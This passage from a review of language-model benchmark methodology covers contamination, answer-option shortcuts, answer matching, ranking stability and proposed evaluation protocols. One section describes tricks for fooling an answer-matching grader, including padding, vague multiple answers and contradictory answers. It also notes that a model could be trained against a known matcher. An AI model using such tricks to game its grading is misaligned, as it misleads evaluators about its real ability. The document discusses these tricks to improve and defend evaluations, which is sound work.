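Small edits to the questions had almost no effect, so the models must have remembered more than the exact wording. Sun and colleagues tested 16 methods meant to preserve a question's meaning, and none clearly improved resistance to contamination on every benchmark where they tried it. For example, translation into Chinese raised resistance from 0.71 to 0.97 on RepliQA, a set of questions about invented people and places, but made no real difference on MMLU.

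The four methods that generate new questions from the old ones improved resistance to contamination on both benchmarks where Sun and colleagues tested them, ARC and MMLU, but the new questions may test something else. One ARC item asks for the products of a reaction between hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide. Its replacement asks how those products compare with the products of other neutralisation reactions. Even methods meant to preserve a question's meaning can make the answer key wrong. TruthfulQA asks at what age people can vote, and the correct answer is that it depends on the country. The method that combines six changes added "In the United States" to the question, which made that answer wrong.

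Fidelity can be low even when a question has not changed. Reordering the options of an MMLU item leaves its content intact, but it changed whether the model was right on 19% of items. Part of the lost fidelity therefore comes from models that are unsure and easily switch answers. Chance also sets a floor, since a model that scores 60% on two unrelated tests would have a fidelity of 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52. The figures of 0.655 and 0.686 are closer to that floor than to 1.

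### Does cleaning change the rankings?

Many people use benchmarks only to compare models, and a fault that raises or lowers every score equally does not affect that comparison. Cao and colleagues list each model's score after pruning and how far it fell, so we can reconstruct the original rankings. A rank correlation of 1 between the original and pruned rankings would mean that the order of the 17 models did not change.

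| Benchmark | Average fall (points) | Rank correlation | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 23.7 | 0.90 | Qwen2-7B, 4th to 10th |
| MMLU | 15.9 | 0.97 | Qwen2-7B, 4th to 7th |
| CMMLU | 12.3 | 0.91 | LLaMA-3-70B, 2nd to 9th |
| OpenBookQA | 11.3 | 0.90 | InternLM-2-7B, 14th to 6th |
| ARC | 10.0 | 0.98 | Two models, by two places |

The top three on MMLU stayed in the same order, and Qwen2-72B remained first on every benchmark except HellaSwag, where InternLM-2.5-7B overtook it. A few models moved much further than the rest. Qwen2-7B lost 45 points on HellaSwag, too many to be noise on a test of 976 items. It may have relied heavily on cues in the endings, but the selection of items could also have contributed to the drop.

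LLaMA-3-70B's result on CMMLU is harder to explain. It lost 29 points, almost twice as many as any other model, although it had scored lower than the much smaller MiniCPM-3 when both were given only the answer options. Its own answer bias therefore probably does not explain the drop, and the published figure may be a mistake.

Other cleaning methods have changed rankings less. *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* removes contaminated items and those that are too easy or too similar to each other, which cuts MMLU by 43% and ARC by 69%. The rankings of 29 models hardly changed (Kendall's tau, another measure of rank agreement, was between 0.95 and 0.98). *MMGist* (2026) cut a pool of 23,250 items, most of which involve images, to 7,262. Scores fell by an average of 20 points, but 25 of the 27 models moved by no more than two places in the ranking.

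Rankings inevitably shift somewhat when a test becomes smaller, so the fairest comparison for a cleaned test is with random subsets of the same size. The rankings of 14 models on the cleaned TruthfulQA had a correlation of 0.915 with the original rankings. The average for 50 random subsets was 0.961, but 8% of them fell below 0.915, so chance could explain the cleaned test's lower correlation.

*BenchMarker* makes the same comparison for ten models across 12 benchmarks. Removing the items found online, or those with shortcuts, left the models' ranking unchanged. Removing items that broke at least two writing rules moved some models by up to two places, more than removing random items did. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first, GPT-5 fell from first to second, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth.

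These changes all involved models with similar scores. The top four were originally within 2 points of each other, and the only other two models to swap places were less than 1 point apart. High rank correlations are easy to get when the models range from very weak to very strong, as they do in most of these studies, because no plausible cleaning would put the weakest model first. A high correlation is therefore little help in choosing between the top two models.

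## Are written answers a better test than multiple choice?

Filtering and rewriting leave the options in the prompt, where a strong model may still find cues. An evaluator can remove those cues by showing the model only the question and having it write an answer. Written answers are harder to mark, however. Software can easily check a letter, but recognizing that "Tōkyō" and "the city of Tokyo" are the same answer requires some understanding of language.

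### Producing an answer and recognising one

Chandak and colleagues describe the difference formally. Let *A* be the set of all correct answers to a question. In a written test, which they call generation, the model produces a response *R*, and the evaluator decides whether *R* belongs to *A*. In a multiple-choice test, which they call discrimination, the model receives one member of *A* along with several wrong answers and only has to identify the correct one.

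A model that could reliably judge whether any answer was correct would pass every multiple-choice test by checking each option in turn. But a model can also pass without this ability, because the test guarantees that one option is right and the model only has to pick the most plausible one.

Writing an answer is usually harder than choosing one when a question has only one correct answer, but it gets easier as the number of correct answers grows. Options can also mislead a model. *LongAudioSpan* (2026), a test of how well models understand long recordings, tested five closed models on the same questions in both formats. In 19% of cases the model clearly passed only in multiple choice, and in 6% only in writing. On one item, all five models wrote the right answer, but four picked a more dramatic wrong option when given the choices.

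### How answer matching works

Chandak and colleagues propose marking written answers by answer matching:

1. The evaluator gives the tested model the question without the options.
2. The model reasons as it likes and writes a final answer.
3. A second model, the matcher, receives the question, the final answer and a reference answer, which is normally the text of the correct option.
4. The matcher decides whether the two answers mean the same thing in the context of the question. The score is the share of answers that match.

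Evaluators have long used language models as judges without giving them a reference answer. Such a judge has to work out whether the answer is correct, which can be nearly as hard as answering the question. A matcher, which compares the answer with a reference, can recognize that 0.5 kilojoules equals 500 joules without being able to solve the chemistry problem. Matching is the worse method when a question has many valid answers. If the task is to draw a network that contains a loop, a judge can check for a loop, but a matcher with one reference network would reject most correct answers.

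### How well the grades agree with the truth

Chandak and colleagues first compared grading methods on the hardest problems in MATH, where a rule-based program can check whether two mathematical expressions are equal. Qwen2.5-7B answered the problems, and the researchers measured how well each method's verdicts agreed with the program's. They used Scott's π, which measures how far two graders agree beyond what chance would produce, given how often they mark answers correct:

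π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If 70% of answers are correct, a grader that accepts everything agrees with the truth 70% of the time, but its π is −0.18.

| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching, DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Answer matching, Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| Judge without a reference answer, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.72 |
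| Tested model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Most probable option text, options not shown | 0.07 |

When multiple choice misjudged the model, 85% of the errors were false positives, in which the model picked the right option for a problem it got wrong in writing. The model's written accuracy, measured by answer matching, was about 52%. These figures imply that it scored about 76% in multiple choice. They also imply that it picked the right option for about 60% of the problems it failed in writing, compared with 25% for blind guessing.

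The figures of 0.97 and 0.26 measure different things, however. The matcher grades the same written answer as the rule-based program, so only a grading mistake can lower its π. In the multiple-choice test the model answers again, so π also falls when the model solves a problem on one attempt and fails it on another. Comparing two written attempts would show how much of the gap comes from this variation between attempts. The comparison between matching and judging avoids this problem, because DeepSeek-V3 graded the same answers with and without the reference.

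No program can check most answers written in ordinary language, so two of the researchers graded about 800 answers by hand on each of two other benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a selection of 198 questions from GPQA. They kept 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that both thought were specific enough to answer without options and had only one correct answer. On these, the larger matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and Qwen3-4B came close. Multiple choice and judges without a reference agreed with human grading much less.

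The human graders also compared each answer with the reference answer, since few people could verify graduate-level answers in so many fields. Their grades therefore show that matchers compare answers much as people do, but would not reveal a mistake in the reference answers.

Other tests of grading with a reference answer give similar results. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026), a panel of three models agreed with the majority human label on 95% of a sample of responses, while pairs of humans agreed on 92%. *SanSi* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 grade 500 answers a second time with reworded instructions, and 97.4% received the same label.

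### Lower scores and different rankings

Models score lower when they have to write their answers. In the 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell by over 20% across models, and the best of 17 models scored 60%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and a panel of five graders, none of which graded its own answers. Across 11 models, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and the best model's score fell from 91% to 77%.

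Lucky guesses can explain most of the average drop from multiple-choice to written scores. If a model scores 66% on four-option questions and guesses at random on those it cannot answer, it can answer about 55% without guessing, which is 4 points above the written score. For the best model, the same correction gives 88%, still 11 points above its written score. Some of that gap may come from questions that make little sense without their options, since the human graders had rejected 72 of the 198 questions.

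*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* reports a much larger gap. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when given the options. Part of this gap may come from the grading, because the study marked written answers by fixed rules, which can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. Only some of the rest comes from models picking the option closest to an answer they calculated, which reasoning models did in about 23% of the cases where they were right with the options and wrong without them.

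A lower score matters less to someone choosing between models if the ranking stays the same, but Chandak and colleagues found that it changed. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 27B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs fell considerably in the ranking, while small commercial models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose. Their suggested explanation is that companies tune their commercial models for conversation. In *ORQA* (2026), a test of occupational knowledge with 480 six-option items, the three leading models scored 78–80% with options and 71–73% in writing, and kept their order. Three models are too few to show that rankings usually stay the same.

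Evaluating the 17 models by answer matching cost no more than multiple choice with DeepSeek-V3 as the matcher, and less with Llama 4 Scout. The tested models wrote longer responses when they saw options. They often solved the problem first, then started again or examined each option in turn when their result was not listed. The matcher's verdicts were brief and added little to the cost.

### Many questions need their options

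An item such as "Which of the following statements is true?" has no answer without its options. Myrzakhan, Bsharat and Shen (2024), in *Open-LLM-Leaderboard*, used a language model to look for items that could be answered without them. They kept 23,839 of 41,955 items from nine benchmarks, including 7,784 of MMLU's 14,042. A manual check found that about 40% of the items rejected in the first pass could have been answered without options, so they added a second pass to recover some of them.

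Different filters also produce different tests. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 items. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* kept 7,130 by searching for telltale phrases and unfinished sentences. Chandak and colleagues used a model to select 5,500, and their human graders then rejected 38% of a sample of 800. A score on "MMLU-Pro without options" therefore means little unless the evaluator publishes the list of items.

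Filtering also changes the mix of subjects. The filtered MMLU-Pro contains far fewer questions in law, psychology and history, because many of them lack the single numerical answer that questions in mathematics and the physical sciences often have. Chandak and colleagues recommend writing new questions for this format, or listing every acceptable answer. They do not recommend matching for tasks such as translation, summarising or coding, where good answers can differ too much from any reference.

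### When the matcher gets it wrong

A reference answer taken from a multiple-choice test is only one person's wording. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), a study of video benchmarks, notes that a model can identify the right event but lose marks for describing it differently, which exaggerates the gap between multiple-choice and written scores. The study's grader rated each answer from 0 to 100. In the median version of the test, about 80% of answers were rated between those two extremes, so the size of the gap depended on where the researchers set the pass mark.

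A matcher may also ignore the reference answer when it conflicts with the model's own answer. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and instructed 13 models to grade strictly by the reference they were given. Half of the answers matched the reference, so always giving the same verdict would score 50%. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mostly because it rejected answers that matched the false reference. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Larger models were not consistently better, and more detailed instructions did not solve the problem.

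Many of these replacements were absurd, and GPT-4o did better with plausible ones (77.1%). But real answer keys contain plausible mistakes and outdated facts. A matcher that overrules a wrong key may grade more fairly, but the benchmark score then depends on the matcher's own knowledge.

Models might also learn to write answers that fool the matcher. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026) tested three simple tricks: padding an answer with extra words, giving several vague answers when unsure, and putting the correct answer first and a contradictory one later. For example, one question is how the wavelengths of light from a lithium ion compare with those from hydrogen. A plain answer is that they are one ninth as long. The evasive version is that they are shorter "often by a factor related to the square of the atomic number".

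These tricks generally lowered scores. When the matcher could only mark answers "correct" or "incorrect", giving vague answers on GPQA-Diamond turned a rejected answer into an accepted one on less than 10% of questions. When it could award partial marks, the same trick raised the mark on between 13% and 49% of questions, counting even the smallest increases. The choice of matcher made more difference than the tricks. Gemma 2 2B was so lenient that it sometimes gave a whole set of answers full marks.

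Khatore and colleagues used the same fixed prompts for every question. A developer who trained a model against a known matcher could probably find better tricks. Chandak and colleagues therefore suggest publishing multiple-choice scores as well, so that a model that does well only under the matcher looks suspicious.

Marking by rules can also be inaccurate. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) reports that an error in a widely used evaluation program caused it to mark only about 70% of MATH's own reference solutions as correct.

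### A memorised answer still passes

Removing the options does not solve the problem of leaked questions. The written version of an old benchmark reuses the same questions and answers, so any that leaked are still in the test. A model that has memorised "Tokyo" as the answer to a question can write it as easily as pick it from a list.

Long answers offer some protection against contamination. In the MATH experiments described earlier, Schaeffer and colleagues found that models had more trouble reproducing longer solutions. Making the models' choice of words more random also cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, because a single wrong word can stop a model from reproducing the rest of a memorised solution. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to almost zero, the level of models that had never seen the test. But their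 largest model had only 344 million parameters and could solve hardly any MATH problems without memorisation. A large model may both remember a solution and understand it well enough to recover from a wrong word.

### Keeping the options but adding more

Evaluators who want to keep automatic marking can try to make the options harder, but going from four options to ten only makes lucky guesses rarer and does not reliably remove the cues. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, when the question was withheld, reasoning models beat chance by more on MMLU-Pro's ten options than other models did on MMLU's four. With the question included, *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) found no significant difference in performance between five and eleven options for GPT-4o and the Llama models on GSM8K problems.

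*Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (Lee and Son, 2026) tested whether models could find the one Korean sentence with a spelling or spacing error among up to 99 correct ones. Lee and Son tested each of 30 faulty sentences 1,000 times at every list length, each time with new distractors in a new order. The table shows the results for their harder set of distractors. The last column shows how much more often a model chose one of the first ten options than the faulty sentence appeared among them.

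| Model | Accuracy, 4 options | Accuracy, 100 options | Prediction for 100 options | Excess choice of first ten (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 85.7% | 67% | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 71.7% | 41% | 2.5 |
| A.X 4.0 | 89.0% | 56.6% | 2% | 1.5 |
| HyperCLOVA X Think | 92.6% | 21.2% | 8% | 52.6 |
| EXAONE 4.0 | 81.2% | 14.0% | 0.1% | 31.2 |

Lee and Son conclude that high scores with few options can hide a lack of competence. The prediction column, which is not from their paper, suggests a simpler explanation. Suppose that a model has a probability *r* of correctly preferring the faulty sentence to any one distractor, independently of the others. Its accuracy is then *r*³ with four options and *r*⁹⁹ with a hundred, so

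accuracy with 100 options = (accuracy with 4 options)³³

Every model did better than this formula predicts, probably because its mistakes were concentrated on a few difficult sentences. We should therefore expect scores to fall a lot on a harder test, even if the models used no shortcuts on the four-option version.

The evidence about position is stronger. Given 100 options, HyperCLOVA X Think chose one of the first 20 in 71% of trials, and EXAONE 4.0 did so in 64%. The other three models did not favor early options. The preference in the first two fits the earlier finding that models use position to break ties when unsure. For most models, the effect of adding options did not come mainly from the longer prompt, because adding thousands of words of irrelevant text usually changed accuracy much less. HyperCLOVA X Think was an exception on the easier set, where its accuracy depended heavily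 on the kind of text added.

The design suits spelling better than most subjects because any correct sentence can serve as a distractor. A history question would need 99 plausible wrong answers, and MMLU-Pro already has problems with its nine. The question is also the same for every item, so the options contain all the information a model needs. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a long list of options stops models from answering without seeing the question.

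### Where multiple choice is still adequate

Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, argue that evaluators can keep multiple choice but should improve it with methods from educational testing. The format remains useful where partial knowledge matters, as in a test of hazardous biology knowledge, and in subjects where few questions have one short answer. It is less useful for predicting how well a model will serve its users. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* cites an analysis of shared chatbot conversations in which only 7.2% of tasks resembled multiple choice.

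A compromise is to have the model reason before it sees the options, which kept multiple-choice scores a good proxy in that study. This method needs no matcher and works for models that can be made to answer with a single letter. But a reasoning model can start reasoning again once it sees the options, which defeats the purpose.

Base models may not follow an instruction to answer a question, but developers still need to test them, often to decide which training data to use. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compared test formats on 26 base models with 2 billion parameters, saving and testing each model at 11 points during training. They preferred formats whose scores rose steadily during training, stood clearly above chance, and ranked the models consistently from one point to the next.

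For these small models, the best format was cloze, in which the evaluator gives only the question and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each option. When only the format changed, cloze won 76% of the time and lettered multiple choice won 20%. Small models often have not learned to connect an answer with its letter. For three larger models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the figures were 61% and 38%. Qian and colleagues could compare these formats only in Finnish and Norwegian, and they treat the change with size as suggestive because it is based on three models.

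The scoring rule mattered even more. Accuracy doesn't improve until the correct answer becomes more probable than the others, so it can miss early progress. For the small models, scoring by the probability of the correct answer won 93% of its comparisons, and scoring by accuracy won 6%. For the larger models, the figures were 63% and 37%. In one example, two evaluation setups that differed in format, scoring rule and other details ranked six Norwegian models in nearly opposite orders, so a developer could have chosen different training data depending on the setup.

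The cloze format did worst in the MATH comparison, with a π of 0.07. The model in that test can reason in writing, but cloze scoring does not allow it to. Qian and colleagues also looked for a steady signal, which they acknowledge may not be the most valid measure of a model's quality. Cloze scores also depend on wording. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) points out that a model can give different probabilities to two phrasings of the same answer, so a developer comparing two sets of training data may choose the one whose style is closer to the test's.

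## What should an evaluation protocol require?

A protocol should start from the decision that someone will make with the score. A fault in the evaluation can be harmless for a developer comparing two training methods, who needs to know only which one gives the better model. The same fault can be serious for a regulator who wants to restrict models above a certain score on hazardous biology, because the regulator needs the score itself to be right.

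### When the order is enough

In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, argues for caring mainly about how models rank. He accepts most of the usual complaints about benchmarks, including that developers overfit to public tests, but points out that ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, guided nearly a decade of real progress. To test how far ImageNet's results carry over, researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data that matches ImageNet only in size, and retrained the main models on it. The models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracies do not carry over even between similar datasets, so Hardt regards rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks.

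Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, cites a 2019 experiment in which researchers built a new test set for ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

This history qualifies the common view that progress requires a reliable benchmark. ImageNet scores overstated how well models would do on new images, but the rankings repeated on a second version of the test, which is close to what measurement theory means by reliability. Adding the same amount *c* to every score does not change its correlation with anything else:

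corr(*X* + *c*, *Y*) = corr(*X*, *Y*)

Developers can make progress with a benchmark that gives every model too high a score, as long as the ranking of the models is repeatable and reflects the ability the developers care about.

Language models may not meet that condition, because the inflation differs between them. Hardt points out that some models have trained on far more material resembling the test, even if no test item leaked, so a worse model may just have been better prepared. The Quanta Magazine interview *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026) introduces him as someone who thinks current benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed.

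His group's remedy is to give every model the same preparation. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 open models on 24 benchmarks, then trained each model on each benchmark's official training items and ranked the models again. They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. Average tau between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on the order of about 76% of model pairs before training and 88% after.

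Training on a benchmark can also teach a model the benchmark's shortcuts, as the option-only classifiers showed, so the rankings might agree partly because all the models had learned similar cues. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence against this when they also ranked the models by how well they predicted ordinary text from 2025, which has no answer options. The agreement between those rankings and the benchmark rankings rose from 0.48 to 0.74.

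The method takes a lot of compute, since it required 1,464 trained models, though none had more than 14 billion parameters. It also requires access to the weights and a suitable training set. It measures a model's potential after further training, so it suits a company that plans to adapt a model but not one that will use the model unchanged.

Hardt compares combining many benchmarks into one ranking to holding an election with many voters, in which no method of adding up preferences is perfect. In some popular collections of benchmarks, adding weak models can change the order of the strongest ones.

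### When the level matters

Koyejo calls a benchmark that gives only a direction a compass and one that can justify trust a certificate. A developer who misreads a compass wastes a training run, but a wrong certificate usually harms users who had no part in the test. A company can pilot a product before committing to it. A regulator often has to decide on public evidence before anyone uses the system, and developers optimise for whatever threshold the rule contains.

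When a score is compared with a threshold, the direction of the error matters as well as its size. Leaked test items make a medical model look more competent than it is, which could harm patients. On a test of hazardous knowledge, they would make a model look more dangerous than it is, which might lead to needless restrictions but is the safer mistake. An evaluator should therefore require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above a competence threshold, and the upper end to be below a hazard threshold. The interval covers only random error, so the evaluator must also estimate the systematic error.

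### Defining the claim

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers and made eight recommendations, several of which concern what a benchmark measures rather than how it is scored. Benchmark designers should define what they want to measure, prevent unrelated skills from affecting the score, choose representative items and explain why the task is relevant. They should also document any reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistical tests and analyse the models' errors.

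The review shows why these steps are needed. Although 78.2% of the papers defined what they measured, almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% used only data that were easy to obtain. Reused exams can also introduce a hidden bias. The American mathematics competition AIME, for example, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, and a good score does not predict how a model will handle larger numbers.

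Bean and colleagues apply their checklist to GSM8K. They conclude that the benchmark is generally valid for grade-school math but needs held-out items and an error analysis, and that extending its results to "logical reasoning" would require more support. Applying the checklist takes little more than the designers' time. However, the recommendations come from expert judgement, and nobody has tested whether benchmarks that follow them predict real performance better.

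Governments have begun to give similar advice. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology released a draft of a voluntary guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide's three parts, which cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results.

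The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, built on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The document advises outside evaluators to define their objective before they start, run several trials per item, report uncertainty, and keep full logs with the model version and settings. It also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. But it does not discuss testing models with the question removed or balancing the positions of correct answers, so an evaluator could follow it closely and still miss answer bias.

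### Option-only accuracy, with intervals

Some models score about the same on multiple-choice tests with and without the question, and a reader cannot tell this from the full score. A protocol for these tests should therefore require evaluators to also report the model's accuracy when it sees only the answer options. This takes one more run, usually with short prompts.

A model may get a high option-only score because it has real knowledge, and a low score does not rule out every shortcut. Developers could also lower the score artificially by training their models to refuse prompts that lack a question. Evaluators should therefore report refusals and investigate high option-only scores rather than subtract them from the benchmark score.

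Both scores need confidence intervals, and so does any difference between two models. Because the models answer the same items, an evaluator can ignore the items on which both are right or both are wrong. If *d* is the share of items that exactly one model gets right, and *g* is the true gap between their scores, then an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level requires about

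number of items = 7.84 × *d* / *g*²

To detect a gap of 2 points between models that differ on 10% of items, a paired comparison needs 7.84 × 0.10 / 0.0004, or about 2,000 items. Comparing the two scores as if they came from separate tests would require about 6,300 items when both models score near 80%. If evaluators publish item-level results, others can make the paired comparison and test far fewer items.

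NIST has proposed more elaborate statistical models in a companion document, AI 800-3, and tried them on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks. In many cases, these methods measured uncertainty more precisely than current ones. Most benchmark papers report no uncertainty intervals, and even simple ones would be far better than none.

### Balanced answer positions

The protocol should place the correct answers at random or rotate the options, so that a model's preference for one position does not distort its scores. Random placement requires no extra runs, while rotation multiplies the number of runs.

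Answer order hardly affects some of the strongest models, so full rotation may seem unnecessary for them. An evaluator with limited resources can randomize the answer order on every question, fully rotate the answers on only a sample, and repeat some prompts unchanged for comparison.

The evaluator should also confirm that the rotated options reach the model. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a program that altered the format of questions to see whether scores changed. On the multiple-choice benchmarks TruthfulQA and BBQ, none of the alterations reached the model, because the scoring code built its own prompt from the original data. An earlier check missed this because it inspected the output of an older prompt builder, where almost all the alterations appeared. An evaluator who saw the scores stay the same would have concluded that the models were robust. Comparing the exact text sent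 to the model before and after each alteration prevents this mistake and takes almost no effort.

### Separate data for tuning and reporting

A filter built with one model can leave items that a stronger model can still answer without seeing the question, and selecting items with the same models that are later ranked can distort their scores. The protocol should require evaluators to name the models that helped to select items and leave them out of the reported results. When the strongest models are the best at finding flaws, the evaluator has to choose between using them as filters and ranking them. Even with different models for each task, selection and ranking are never fully independent, because models from different companies often favour the same options.

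Prompts should also be tuned on separate items from those used for the final score. An evaluator who tries twenty prompts and reports the best result on the items used to choose it will overstate the model's performance. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in the process. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final score.

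That split would make scores on a small benchmark much less precise. If 250 of 1,000 items remain for reporting, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 5 points, compared with 2.5 points on the full set. The Network acknowledges that the number of tuning items matters more than the percentage. For a multiple-choice test with a simple prompt, a few dozen tuning items from outside the benchmark should usually be enough.

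### Contamination checks and fresh items

No single contamination test is accurate enough to rely on, so a protocol should require at least two that can fail for different reasons. An evaluator might compare scores on old and new items and check whether the model can reproduce wrong answer options that have been hidden from it. Both tests need unseen control items from the same source.

At the $270 per question estimated for GPQA, 500 good control items would cost $135,000. The cheapest approach is to withhold a random part of the pool from the start. Items written after a model's training cutoff also work, but only until developers train the next model. New batches may also be harder or easier than old ones, so evaluators have to retest earlier models on each batch before comparing scores across years.

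Keeping test items private makes them last longer but does not fully protect them from contamination. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) points out that an evaluator who tests a closed model usually sends the items to its developer, who may store them and train on them. A contract that forbids this helps, but outsiders cannot easily confirm that the developer has complied. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has a new programme in which it tests models on data that it withholds from developers, starting with models that process images and text.

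Keeping test items secret also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries, has a public development set of 1,534 items and a hidden test set that determines its official ranking. *SALUS* (2026) estimates that 37% of the public items contain errors. Nobody outside the project can check whether the hidden items have fewer errors, so the paper advises caution about small differences at the top of the ranking.

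Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, raise a different doubt about private tests. They studied saturation, the point at which a benchmark can no longer separate the best models, in 60 benchmarks. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, *s*₁ and *s*₅, with the standard error (SE) of that gap:

saturation = exp( −((*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE)² )

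A value near 1 means the top five models are indistinguishable. Almost half of the benchmarks scored 0.7 or higher, and private tests were no less saturated than public ones. But only 4 of the 60 were private, too few to show that privacy makes no difference. A private test will also saturate without any leakage once all the leading models have learned the subject, and their high scores will then be accurate.

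The index depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they treated a benchmark with *n* items as if it had only √*n*. On a 1,000-item test with a best score of 80% and a fifth-best of 75%, this gives a saturation of about 0.80, which counts as high. With the usual standard error, it would be below 0.001. The formula also gives larger tests lower saturation for the same scores, which partly explains their finding that larger tests resist saturation.

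Private test items are worth using to guard against leakage, provided that someone independent can inspect them. A good compromise is to let outside auditors see the items under a confidentiality agreement, and to publish each batch with its answers once it is no longer used for testing.

### A second format

Some models drop in the rankings when they have to write their answers, so a protocol should test a sample of items with written answers as well as multiple choice. A few hundred items are enough to reveal a large change. This requires a grading model and people to check its grades, a step the International Network considers essential for any automated grader.

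Some questions don't make sense without their options, so the evaluator should list the sampled items and report both scores for the same sample. A written test also may not stay useful for longer. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between tests with fixed answers and those with open ones, although their index has the weakness described above.

### Audits of the answer key and the grader

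Scoring mistakes can greatly change a model's ranking. A post by the Stanford AI Lab reports that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last among the models compared on GSM8K, but second after researchers revised the benchmark.

Most of that rise may have come from fixing the grader rather than the questions. In a check of the first 100 items, people judged about 30 to be invalid. Roughly 28 of these had grading problems, such as software that accepted "4" but rejected "$4.00". One was ambiguous, and one had a wrong answer in the key. A strong model that formats its answers differently could lose many marks this way. The post does not separate the effects of the two kinds of correction. Its error rates are also inconsistent, with 88 faulty questions given as 5% in one place and as 8.8% (88 out of 997) in another.

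Checking thousands of items by hand is slow, but statistical signs can help reviewers decide which to check first. If an item is sound, models that do well on the whole test should be more likely to answer it correctly. When the best models fail an item that weak ones pass, the answer key may be wrong. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) used such signs to guide expert reviewers on nine benchmarks. On the benchmark where this worked best, 84% of the 50 most suspicious items were faulty.

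This method can also flag a sound item that tests a different skill from the rest, and it can miss an error that affects all models equally. Experts should therefore also review a random sample, which gives an estimate of how many errors remain. Finding some errors requires local knowledge. In a Thai exam benchmark, a native speaker found that scanning software had confused the Thai numerals for three and seven, which made some of the answers wrong.

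Deleting faulty items may favour some models, especially if reviewers look only at the items that one model failed. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) recommends publishing the audited score beside the original one. On five benchmarks for AI agents, removing only the tasks with major flaws changed scores enough to affect rankings.

### Audit trails and repeated checks

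Ganhotra wants an audit trail beside every leaderboard. It should show how people reviewed the items, what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests enforce, how they guarded against leaks, and how models score on any cleaner subset. OpenAI published its conclusions about the two SWE-bench tests but not its verdict on each task, so other researchers cannot apply its corrections.

He wants the same standard for companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on its Expert-SWE test, up from 68.5% for the previous model, without explaining what the test contained or how anyone had checked it. Even if a company reasonably withholds the items to avoid ruining the test, it could still publish the number of items, the error rate auditors found and the results of its contamination checks.

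Open records help only if someone examines them, so a protocol should assign someone to rerun the grader on a sample of results and should require new scores after every correction. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes scoring errors in HAL, a public leaderboard for AI agents, that were found only because an outside reader decrypted the archived results and reran the graders. The maintainers fixed the code quickly, but the fix did not change the scores they had already published. The errors did not affect which generation of models appeared stronger, but they did affect closer comparisons.

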